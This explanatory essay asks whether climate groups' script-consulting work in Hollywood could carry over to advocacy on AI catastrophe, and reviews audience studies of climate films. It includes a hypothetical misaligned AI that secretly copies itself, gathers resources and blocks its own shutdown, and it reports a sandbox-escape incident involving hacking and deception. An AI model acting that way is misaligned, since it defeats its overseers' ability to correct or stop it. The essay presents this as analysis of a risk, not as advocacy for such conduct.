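# How climate change and AI catastrophe differ as subjects for advocacy in film and television

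## What climate groups do in Hollywood and why AI safety groups might copy it

Entertainment advocacy is the organised effort to influence what films, television, novels and games say about a public issue. The US military has helped to make Hollywood films since the Second World War. Hollywood, Health & Society, a grant-funded programme at the University of Southern California, answers television writers' questions about medicine, science and safety for free. It reports that it has supplied information or experts for more than 2,600 aired storylines, on series from *Grey's Anatomy* to *The Penguin* (Hollywood, Health & Society, 2024). Climate groups set up services for screenwriters around 2019, and some people who worry about advanced AI would like to do the same for their subject.

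AI safety groups worry about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, defined this as a system that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks in *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), its brief for a creative contest. In these accounts, catastrophe usually results from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

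Suppose a company trains an AI system to run its data centres and rewards it for every job it completes. The company wants useful work, but in training more computing power always led to a higher score, so the system ends up pursuing computing power. While it is weak it behaves well, because engineers correct it when it doesn't. Once it is more capable than the engineers, it copies itself to machines they don't know about, earns money online, and pays or persuades people to build more power stations and chip factories. Anyone who could switch it off might stop it from getting more computing power, so it makes sure that nobody can. If the system is better than people at getting control of land, electricity and its off switch, this ends badly for them even if it doesn't hate them.

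AI safety groups are the nonprofits and research organisations that try to prevent AI catastrophe. Climate groups work with screenwriters, and there is a case for AI safety groups to do the same.

### How the climate storytelling programme works

Climate groups working in Hollywood typically measure how rarely scripts mention climate change, publish the figure, offer writers a guide and access to experts, consult on individual scripts, and then measure what audiences took away. Most of the examples here come from two American organisations. Good Energy is a nonprofit story consultancy, and Rewrite the Future is a programme of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

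Good Energy grew out of work on an episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*. In 2018 one of the show's writers was planning a story about a young woman who confronts her powerful evangelical father over climate change. During his research he learned of a real woman like this, Anna Jane Joyner, a climate campaigner whose father leads a megachurch. Joyner told the story to the journalist David Roberts in *How climate change is portrayed in popular culture*, an episode of his podcast Volts. She helped with the script, then asked the writer to introduce her to all his screenwriter friends so that she could find out why climate change so rarely came up in their work. According to Good Energy, the people she interviewed were keen to write about it but afraid of alienating or boring the audience. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, provided early funding,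 and Good Energy launched in July 2019.

Good Energy then commissioned the count from the Media Impact Project, a research group in the same university centre as Hollywood, Health & Society. The researchers searched for 36 words and phrases, among them "global warming", "sea level rise", "solar panels" and "deforestation", in the scripts of 37,453 television episodes and films that aired in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Good Energy's *Research Findings* reports that 2.8% of the scripts (about 1,050) contained at least one of these terms, and fewer than 0.56% (about 210) contained "climate change". The word "dog" appeared almost 13 times as often as all the climate terms together.

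A figure like the 2.8% is a mention count, which is the share of scripts that contain words from a fixed list on a subject. The measure is crude. It includes a sitcom in which a character grumbles about the neighbours' solar panels, but misses a drama set in a flooded city if nobody in it uses a word on the list. Good Energy concedes that keywords are not "the be-all and end-all". The crudeness hardly matters in a campaign to show that a subject is neglected, because that takes only a low number, and 2.8% is very low.

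Good Energy turned the number into an argument by comparing it with viewers' own lives. It cited surveys in which one American in three was "alarmed" about climate change, and noted that a climate disaster had hit four in ten Americans in 2021 alone. It also cites a figure of 75%, but that includes people who are merely "cautious". In the commissioned research, viewers also felt they cared more about the climate than the characters they watched did. Good Energy could therefore tell writers that they were leaving out something their audience already lived with, which is easier than asking them to help a cause.

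Writers can learn from a low count that they have left something out, but not how to put it in. Roberts gives an example of why they need help. Around 2007, NBC held a "Green Week", for which its shows had to include environmental content. The writers knew only that environmentalists nag, so in show after show, as Roberts remembers it, a character became obsessed with recycling, pestered everyone else, and got over it by the end of the episode. The week raised the number of mentions, but Roberts thinks it otherwise only confirmed the idea that green people are tedious. Joyner largely agrees. She thinks almost any mention of climate change is better than silence, but she suspects that stories that shame people about their plastic straws do more harm than leaving the subject out.

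Good Energy published a playbook for screenwriters in April 2022. It was based on interviews with writers, many of whom felt too guilty about their own carbon footprints to write confidently about climate change. The playbook and the accompanying consulting steer writers away from scolding and, more gently, from apocalyptic stories, but leave the story to them. Within weeks, the campaign reached screenwriters' own media when the screenwriter John August (2022) talked to two of the people behind it in *Scriptnotes, Episode 547*.

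From the mid-2000s, NRDC made successful documentaries about oceans, oil spills and wildlife. One of them, *Sonic Sea*, on underwater noise, won two Emmys and helped the push for quieter ships. But documentaries tend to reach a small audience that has chosen to watch a film about the environment. To reach other people, NRDC launched Rewrite the Future at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020.

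The programme's staff hold public panels, where they meet writers and executives. Some of these invite them to give a private presentation at a studio, which may lead to work on a particular script. Trust is hard to win at every stage, so the staff claim expertise only in climate change and leave the storytelling to the writers. Working on a series already on air is the fastest way to get climate change on screen, but the premise and characters are fixed, and the series may have room only for a subplot or a line of dialogue. A film in development can cover much more, but it may never get made.

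One of their consultations shows how much work a single attempt takes. A funder wanted to reach centre-right viewers. The staff obtained audience data, shortlisted shows that such viewers watch, and realised they already knew a writer on one of the highest-rated. They interviewed seven NRDC specialists, researched the place where the show is set, and wrote a 4,500-word memo of real events that could become plots. The writer liked it and pitched one of the stories to the showrunner, the person in charge of the series, but it had gone no further when the staff described the case. They also spent a year reading drafts of a family film about a teenager who changes global climate policy. An NRDC oceans expert shaped important plot points, but the film was still looking for money.

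### What the measurements show

Climate groups and researchers also measure what appears on screen and how it affects viewers. To measure what appears on screen, Good Energy and a Colby College team led by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of environmental literature, developed the Climate Reality Check. They modelled it on the Bechdel-Wallace test, which checks whether two women in a film talk to each other about something other than a man. The Climate Reality Check tests whether climate change exists in the world of the story and whether a character knows it. It applies only to stories set on Earth in the recent past, the present or the near future.

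Buck Lab and Good Energy's *Climate Reality On-Screen* (2024) applied the test to 250 of the most popular films released between 2013 and 2022. Climate change existed in 12.8% of the films, and 9.6% passed both parts. These shares are well above the 2.8% in the earlier study, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because human coders can spot a drowned coastline that a word search would miss, and the sample excluded fantasy, films set on distant planets and most period pieces. Only 3.6% of the films mentioned climate change in two or more scenes.

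The films nominated for Oscars provide a yearly update. Three of 13 eligible films passed in 2024 and one of 10 in 2025. *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (Ethos, 2026) reported that five of 16, or 31%, passed in 2026, the highest share in the three years of the exercise. Because so few films are eligible each year, a couple of them can cause a sharp drop or a record high, which makes the yearly figures better publicity than evidence of a trend. The large sample is more reliable, and in it the share of films in which climate change exists rose from 8% in 2013–2017 to 17.6% in 2018–2022.

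The programme probably explains little of that rise. Good Energy launched in mid-2019 and published its playbook in April 2022, and films take years to make, so many in the later group must have had finished scripts before anyone could have consulted on them. Writers were probably responding to the same fires and headlines as everybody else. Good Energy's commercial argument is also uncertain. Films that passed the test earned $429 million on average, against $390 million for films that failed both parts, but those are plain averages over 20 and 194 films respectively, and one or two franchise hits could account for the gap.

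The test is also deliberately easy to pass. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film about the hunt for a rogue AI, passes because an intelligence official predicts a war over "a rapidly shrinking ecosystem".

Evidence about viewers is more limited. The Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* describes a study of *Extrapolations*, an Apple TV+ drama set in a climate-damaged future. Viewers felt the show had shaped their knowledge and attitudes, and some felt inspired to act. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar people who never saw the show, particularly because people who choose to watch an eight-part drama about climate change are likely to care about it already.

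### What AI safety groups do now

For about a decade, AI safety donors focused on persuading elites. They put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that urged universities, governments and other institutions to take extinction risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026. The public did not come to share this concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, found that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. AI safety groups have therefore turned to popular media, so far mostly online video.

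Audience size explains why AI safety groups work with online creators. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, the Inquirer reports, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a scheme for online creators. In September 2026 its *Digital Media Accelerator* made stories of how people might lose control of advanced AI one of its three priorities. Its examples of work it might fund include explainer videos, a TikTok news channel, newsletters and podcasts, but no scripted dramas.

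The most organised effort to recruit communicators is the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco. Its first round ran from January to March 2026. The organisers chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants, and the Inquirer found former climate activists among them. For eight weeks, 60% of what the fellows made had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one of the founders reports more than 260 pieces and an estimated 7 million views. That is around 27,000 views per piece, and views are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. A second round of 14 fellows began in September 2026. *Meet the Fellows*, the announcement, lists a campaign strategist who was once public narrative lead of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organisation. So people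 are already moving from climate advocacy to AI advocacy, although they are moving into social media rather than script consulting.

Fiction plays a smaller part. The best-known example is *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd. In it, a television show's writers must make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning acts, in effect, as their script consultant by explaining how such a system might behave. The Future of Life Institute supported the film with a prize. Its 2024 contest drew more than 180 entries, and the organisers liked *Writing Doom* so much that they added a $20,000 grand prize to the five planned awards. Shepherd has had to rely on anecdotes to judge the film's effect. In *Seat at the Table*, a post about her next short film, she asks people to show it to friends and report back,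 because it is "always hard to gauge" how a film affects viewers who know little about AI.

The institute has also funded an established Hollywood organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Southern California* (2023) records a $170,000 grant to Hollywood, Health & Society for educating people about nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, "such as autonomous weapons", and for encouraging hopeful visions of a future with AI. The two organisations had already worked together on a screenwriting contest. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Call for Script Entries That Envision a Better Future* (2022) offered finalists cash, mentors and expert consultations on their revisions. Stories had to be set in a future where people would want to live. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias* describes a panel the two organisations put on for television writers about AI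 weapons and how to depict them. One of the speakers had won an award for "Killer Robots", an episode of *Madam Secretary*, the same series that gave Good Energy its start.

A writer with a question about AI can therefore get free help, but the service treats AI as one topic among dozens, and the grant record covers weapons and misuse without mentioning extinction. A search found no script-consulting service devoted to AI catastrophe. The closest is Plausible Studios, a collective of writers with backgrounds in machine learning, forecasting, policy and journalism, who write screen stories about AI futures and offer consulting. Their site lists no clients and does not single out catastrophe.

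In NRDC's terms, AI safety groups are still at the documentary stage. Most of the work they fund informs people who have clicked on a video about AI or science. That is worth doing, but it misses the far larger audience that watches hospital dramas and other scripted shows. NRDC moved into scripted entertainment to reach those people. The same reasoning appeals to AI groups, and some of their supporters would go further and back an AI blockbuster. If they copied climate groups, they would also avoid years of trial and error, because Good Energy has already learned through interviews what scares writers off a subject, and anyone can read the results.

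### When a difference between the two subjects matters

A difference between climate change and AI catastrophe weakens the case for copying the climate programme only if it removes something that one of the programme's steps relied on. Most of the differences do not. For example, greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, farms and furnaces, whereas a small number of companies build the most advanced AI. That matters a great deal for drafting laws, but it doesn't affect whether a consultant can read a script and suggest improvements.

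| Step | What it relied on in the case of climate change |
|---|---|
| Find that the subject is missing | Few scripts touched on it at all |
| Publish the number | Viewers already lived with the subject, so its absence looked strange |
| Offer a guide and experts | Scientists agreed on the basic facts, and writers trusted the people who passed them on |
| Consult on scripts | Characters could see it, feel it or talk about it in an ordinary scene |
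| Measure the audience | Researchers could look for a change in viewers that would help with the problem |

If films about dangerous AI turn out to be plentiful, a count of mentions would be high, and AI safety groups would have no basis for a campaign against "AI silence". The rest of the programme might still work, but the groups would have to argue for more accurate portrayals of AI rather than more of them. Hollywood, Health & Society built its service on medical accuracy, although television has always had plenty of hospital shows, and Joyner was advising on a script before anyone had counted mentions.

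Trouble at the third step would be more serious, because both the guide and the script notes draw on it. If the experts disagree about the basic facts, a consultant can only give the writers another opinion. A few differences may favour AI. Unlike carbon dioxide, a misaligned system can talk, lie and bargain with the hero.

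## The case for copying the climate programme

Supporters of copying the climate programme argue that climate change and AI catastrophe pose much the same problem. Many parties add to the danger, none of them can stop it alone, and the worst outcomes are hard to picture. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, compares the two in detail. Deepfakes, lost jobs and a possible loss of control over AI all come from growing AI capabilities, just as heatwaves, droughts and rising seas all come from greenhouse gases. The obvious remedies are painful (use far less energy, stop developing advanced models), so governments will have to act, and some measures will need international agreement.

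On this view, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, so public opinion matters. *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, a more recent blog post, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris used to think that preventing misalignment would take a profound new insight. He now thinks developers could probably deal with most of the problem by taking about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard.

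The other argument for copying the climate programme is that stories reach people whom reports do not. Joyner, the founder of Good Energy, told Nugent (2022), in *Imagine if Hollywood Actually Made Realistic Climate Stories*, "You have to feel something before you're willing to do something". She modelled her method on two groups that advise on how film and television portray immigrants and Indigenous people. If advocates could adapt script consulting from immigration to climate, they might be able to adapt it to AI too.

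### Lessons from climate's early years

According to the 2023 essay, climate campaigners once had at least as much reason to despair as the many people who felt, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, that AI was already out of hand. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they cost in 2023, and oil and car companies opposed any serious action. Scientists had begun to see climate change as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, but the first World Climate Conference did not meet until 1979, and the Paris Agreement came in 2015.

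In the meantime, campaigners built organisations, got to know politicians and worked out policies. When the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cutting emissions, many of its provisions were well designed because specialist groups had spent years on the details.

The essay therefore advises AI campaigners to build support gradually instead of looking for an immediate solution. They should treat anyone who worries about any harm from AI as an ally, explain the basic ideas repeatedly in plain words, and pursue small victories, such as a rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. They should also present the problem as one people can work on, because messages of doom make people give up. Script consulting suits this advice because it is slow, depends on personal relationships, and its effect builds over many scripts. Nugent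 reports that Joyner aims for half of all scripts to refer to climate change by 2030, even if only in passing.

The history shows that people can get past early confusion, but also that this took about sixty years. The essay concedes that AI will probably move faster than the climate, perhaps much faster, and that it might escape human control before anyone sees the danger coming. Even so, it assumes that the really serious risks lie in the medium and long term. Someone who expects them within a few years can accept the essay's whole account of climate history and still think patience is the wrong lesson.

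One reader objected that climate activism is mostly an example of what to avoid. The comment is a polemic, much of it about energy policy, but its point about predictions is good. A movement loses credibility if every generation of young people hears that the world has fifteen years left, then reaches its thirties and finds that little has changed. An AI film that opens in a recognisable year and ends in extinction could lose credibility in the same way once that year has passed.

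### The AI blockbuster

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a blockbuster film about the danger of AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can.) The post argues that expert warnings have failed, since a public call for a six-month pause in AI development came to nothing and companies are spending billions on superintelligence. According to the post, most people know of the danger only from *The Terminator*, dismiss it as silly, and won't read articles on the theory of misalignment. It concludes that a well-made blockbuster "may be the only way" to change public opinion, and that politicians may not pass meaningful laws until opinion changes.

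The film would begin in mid-2025, with flawed chatbots, clumsy AI agents and thinly disguised versions of real company heads. AI would improve so gradually that the world would end only in the last few minutes, because the author thinks people badly underestimate exponential growth. The means of killing would be easy to imagine. For example, people might get used to drones doing routine jobs, then companies might connect the drones to the latest AI models, and the drones might spray cities with a biological weapon. The script would also cover remedies such as limits on computing power and compulsory safety tests.

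Good Energy's approach is very different. It wants climate change to appear in all sorts of stories and steers writers away from the apocalypse. Joyner told Nugent that the feeling "can't just be fear". The blockbuster depends on fear and is modelled on *The Day After Tomorrow*, the 2004 disaster film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. People who want to learn from the climate movement therefore disagree about which part of its record to copy.

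The first practical objection in the comments was about money. One commenter recalled that the whole field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had about $150 million, and asked whether it could afford a film at all. *The Day After Tomorrow* took in more than $550 million, roughly four times its budget, according to *Lights, Camera, Climate* (Pierre-Louis, 2021), so it must have cost about $140 million, nearly as much as the whole field had. But no charity had to pay for it, because several studios bid for the rights.

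Another commenter made the same point about AI. At least two films about misalignment were already in production, so Hollywood itself was the obvious source of money, and supporters could help by writing story outlines or talking to people in the industry. The point about money seems right to me, and it makes the proposal much more like the climate programme, because a studio that is already paying for a film may still want advice on the script.

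Other commenters worried about the story. One thought there had been "a thousand" films about evil AI and wanted one about an AI that is only trying to do what it was told. Such an AI is harder to dramatise than a malicious one. Its behaviour often involves what the commenters call "goodharting", or pursuing a measure of success until it no longer tracks what people wanted. One commenter said this was the concept they struggled most to explain at work. Another wanted the hero to be an ordinary person rather than a famous AI theorist.

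The proposal also relies on precedents such as *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched. The author repeats the story that Ronald Reagan found it deeply depressing and became more willing to pursue arms control partly because of it. But as the author admits, viewers in 1983 already had good reason to think that nuclear war could kill them. The film sharpened an existing fear, whereas an AI film would have to create one in many of its viewers. The author also credits *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, with leading to regulation, but offers no evidence. The two climate examples have better support.

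### What the climate films did to their audiences

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change at Yale, saw the trailers for *The Day After Tomorrow* and realised that the film's release would be a natural experiment. He ran national surveys a week before it opened, three weeks after, and four months later. His article, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72% of people who had not seen the film. The two groups still differed after he controlled for demographic and political factors.

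According to the LessWrong proposal, the film changed voting patterns, but Leiserowitz measured only how people intended to vote. About a tenth of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it raised concern across the country by only about one percentage point. Some of the gap may have existed beforehand, since people already worried about the climate may have been keener to see the film.

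*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 301 filmgoers at a cinema in Norwich, and avoided that last problem by questioning the same people before and after the film. The results support the idea that a blockbuster can reach people a documentary would miss, since 74% of the audience came because they liked the trailer and only 5% because they were interested in films about climate change or the environment. Average concern about climate change rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale.

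Yet after the film, the same viewers thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Lowe and colleagues think viewers saw the extreme events as science fiction. One complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". This should worry anyone planning an AI blockbuster, because the public already tends to treat AI catastrophe as science fiction.

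Viewers can also learn a film's mistakes. In Leiserowitz's surveys, people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow* were more likely than others to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. Svoboda (2026) says in *Ask a GW Expert* that, because of the film, a frozen world is still one of the more popular misconceptions about climate change.

The effects seem to have faded quickly. Lowe and colleagues held focus groups with 11 of the Norwich viewers a month later and found that their sense of urgency had weakened. Leiserowitz designed his third survey to look for lasting effects, but he reported no result from it in his article.

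The evidence on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, is similar. The proposal cites Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), which covers two studies, one of cinemagoers and one of students. Watching the film increased all three things in the paper's title, but in the second study, willingness to act did not necessarily turn into action a month later. The proposal presents this result fairly, with a warning that changes in behaviour wear off without continued coverage.

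Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, examined one seller's records of 12,902 carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that cut emissions. He compared sales in postal areas within ten miles of a place showing the film with sales further away. In the two months after the film's release, sales in the nearer areas rose by about 50% relative to the others. This is good evidence that the film caused the increase, because the two groups had followed similar trends before it opened and did so again afterwards.

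But the increase was only about 182 offsets at that seller, and it had fallen to almost nothing by October 2006. Purchases did not rise again a year later, when buyers would have needed to renew. The seller did not send them a specific reminder, though one might have helped.

The longest follow-up concerned *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 film that combines documentary footage with a story set in a ruined future. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, questioned 241 viewers in Edinburgh. They left the cinema more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something, but both effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, found no lasting change in these attitudes among the 104 viewers who answered again after more than a year. Some viewers did report changing their behaviour. The audience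 was unusual, however, because 82% arrived already "very concerned" about climate change.

The studies support the claim that a film can make people more concerned for a few weeks. They don't show that one film can permanently change public opinion, and none tested whether a film led to a law. This loss of concern may matter less for AI than for climate change. A household has to keep its emissions down for years, whereas a legislature can pass a law in one session and leave it in force after the public has lost interest. Brief public concern could be enough to get a law passed if campaigners had a bill ready.

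Advocates copying the climate programme would need to be ready before a film opens. In a separate study that Leiserowitz describes, he and a colleague tracked visits to six websites about global warming around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Public interest was high from 10 days before the film opened until 19 days after. Two of the organisations waited until the release date to launch their sites and missed the first week of heightened interest.

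If concern fades within weeks, a steady supply of stories may also work better than a single blockbuster. That favours Good Energy's approach, although none of these studies tested whether small mentions have a cumulative effect.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

One similar survey concerns AI catastrophe, but it measured the effect of a public talk. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

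In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

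Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, though ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour, or from a wish to agree with the speaker. Soares was also one of the two researchers. The second survey came straight after the event, which is also when the climate films had their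 largest effects.

The result is some evidence that the argument can persuade newcomers who hear it in full, and a television audience would include many newcomers. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of drama. Soares could state his claim outright and answer objections, whereas a character in a thriller has only a few lines to do this, and viewers can always dismiss the disaster as the scriptwriter's invention, as some did in Norwich. A better test would be to randomly assign people to watch either a drama about AI catastrophe or an unrelated one, then ask both groups the same questions that evening and again three months later.

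## The case that the climate programme does not fit AI

Climate groups had three advantages when they approached screenwriters. They could hand writers settled facts, the harm was already part of ordinary life, and hardly any scripts mentioned the subject. The case against copying them is that AI safety groups have none of these advantages. A search found nobody who makes the whole argument about film and television. Most of it comes from debates about how to explain AI risk to the public, and applying it to screenwriters takes some assembly:

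1. A guide for writers needs content that experts agree on. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but AI researchers don't agree that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone.
2. Mentioning a problem makes a story more realistic only if the problem is already part of the characters' world. Climate change is, and AI catastrophe isn't.
3. A mention count can show neglect only if mentions are rare. Climate change rarely came up in scripts, but films about dangerous AI are common.
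4. So AI safety groups can't use the guide, the passing mention or the count, and there is no point in copying the programme.

The premises do not support so broad a conclusion, because each rules out a different part of the programme. A group could drop the count and still keep the guide, the script notes and the audience surveys.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's 2026 essay, points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI's promised benefits make restraint much harder to argue for, but they don't stop anyone from writing about the danger. A story might even have a better villain if the machine cures the hero's mother before it turns on the hero.

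### Without consensus, a guide has no agreed content

The argument about consensus comes from a forum discussion of a proposed website. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. All of them doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. Trötzmüller suggested answering such doubts with a site modelled on Skeptical Science, which answers common arguments against climate science at several levels of difficulty. Good Energy's playbook similarly gives non-experts material to draw on.

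A commenter called Marshall objected that Skeptical Science exists largely to rebut misinformation, which suits climate change because scientists essentially agree that people are causing it. Marshall asked whether experts agree as strongly about extinction from AI, and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the sceptics' best arguments. If not, Marshall argued, that work should come first.

Another commenter, Eli Rose, replied that there was no such agreement, and that AI risk "just isn't a field of study in the same way" as climate science, so it is unclear who the experts are. AI researchers may be the best candidates, but their job is to make the next improvement, and they don't specialise in forecasting where all the improvements together will lead or how they will affect the world.

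Marshall agreed and did not expect much consensus even once the field had matured. Scientists who study the climate or asteroid impacts can check their mathematical models against a long historical record, so they have less to argue about. Marshall concluded that a campaign to educate sceptics suits a mature field with high consensus, whereas a young field gains more from engaging constructively with sceptics.

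A screenwriter who asks Good Energy whether greenhouse gases warm the planet will get the answer that almost any climate scientist would give. But if the writer asks an AI safety group whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off, the answer may depend on which expert responds. A consultant who presents one expert's view as settled science misleads the writer.

One reason the climate programme does not fit AI is a shortage of measurements. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) writes that climate change has "legibility". Scientists have thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and there is a settled vocabulary for what to do. AI has nothing comparable. Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a highly capable system shares its makers' aims or only behaves well under test conditions.

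In an online argument over whether people who dismiss AI risk resemble climate deniers, one participant guessed that climate science rests on trillions of data points or more, and the case for AI risk on about a hundred at most. Nobody defined a data point, so the numbers mean little, but the reasoning is good. A mass of evidence can persuade people who started out very doubtful, but when evidence is thin, people's conclusions depend on their starting assumptions, and two reasonable people can disagree. The participant still thought AI risk was real and agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but objected to calling the doubters irrational.

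*Is AI safety the new climate change?* finds the two subjects very alike, but says the most striking difference between them is that the effects of transformative AI are less well understood.

Some sceptics are also tired of stories. Trötzmüller's interviewees complained that they heard about AI risk mostly through analogies, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. One wanted technical detail instead of more short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe. But the interviews also included the remark that his stories are great for drawing in casual readers, and most television viewers would be closer to casual readers than to people who have spent 50 hours on the subject.

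One reply is that climate campaigners gained less from the scientific consensus than they had hoped. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, they spent years repeating that 97% of scientists agree, but this did little to connect the climate with people's daily lives. More personal arguments worked better, such as the example of a summer when the author's daughter missed many days of school in the Netherlands.

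That helps with audiences, but a writer still needs to know what to put in the script. The better reply is that experts need to agree only on what the guide contains. It could explain how companies train AI systems and what safety tests have found, then set out where researchers disagree about extinction. A writer who knows how a disaster could plausibly unfold can write it without knowing whether its probability is 2% or 50%. The forum exchange also dates from July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so later surveys are better evidence of how far experts disagree.

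### Without visible harm, a mention is not realism

Good Energy's *What is a Climate Lens?* calls climate change "the universal backdrop" and quotes the screenwriter Dorothy Fortenberry: "If climate isn't in your story, it's science fiction." Joyner argued in Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Good Energy Launches Groundbreaking Resource to Help Hollywood Accurately Portray Climate Crisis* that climate change is already part of any story set today or in the near future.

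On this view, mentioning climate change makes a script more accurate. If a character in a romantic comedy complains that wildfire smoke has closed her son's school, the scene is more realistic, and nobody has to accept a forecast for 2100.

Fortenberry's line is reversed for AI catastrophe, because a realistic story leaves it out and including it makes the story science fiction. A character can say over dinner that AI might kill everyone, as real people do, but that scene accurately portrays a worried person without showing the danger itself.

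Writers could show today's AI harms, such as a deepfake or a lost job, but these may not represent AI catastrophe the way a wildfire represents climate catastrophe. Eugene Norman, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, argued that future climate damage is the same process as today's, only accelerated. By contrast, nothing guarantees that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, leads to superintelligence.

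Norman was sure that it won't, because algorithms don't become self-aware. This part of the objection is weak, since a system can seize computing power in pursuit of a goal without being self-aware. The rest is harder to dismiss. Viewers who see a burning town are watching an early instance of what climate groups warn about, whereas a deepfake is a crime that people commit with AI, which is a different problem from an AI system that nobody can control.

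In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

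For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants, who had treated the danger as conjecture in the first round, now saw it as real.

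The summary gives no figures for the size of the effect. The second script also included an admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. A hack is also far less serious than extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that people soon countered that this was a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off. A writer who used the incident would have to get its cause right. Still, it gives writers a real case of an AI system doing what its makers did not want, and Norman had objected on the assumption that there was no such case.

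### Without scarcity, a mention count measures nothing useful

In Good Energy's guide, Mary Laws, who wrote for *Succession*, says that writers understand how to tell stories about gender, race and war but have no such history with climate change. Writers do have a history of telling stories about AI. When Engagious described the Hugging Face incident, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script's reference to Hollywood may have prompted them, but they had many existing stories to draw on.

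Viewers asked about climate change did much worse. *A Glaring Absence* (Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal, 2022), the source of the 2.8% figure, found that people struggled to recall any recent portrayal. The two films they named most often were *The Day After Tomorrow*, by then 18 years old, and *2012*, whose disasters are not caused by climate change.

A mention count for AI would therefore depend heavily on the list of words. "Robot" would pick up sitcoms with a robot vacuum cleaner, while "misalignment" would pick up almost nothing because screenwriters avoid jargon. A higher count would not clearly be progress, either. If *The Terminator* has made the danger look silly, as *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* says, more films like it could make matters worse. To find out whether they would, researchers would have to study what the existing films show.

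But the count was crude for climate stories too. Giaccardi and colleagues did not check whether each keyword had anything to do with the climate, and they note that "save the planet" might not. (In a superhero film it probably doesn't.)

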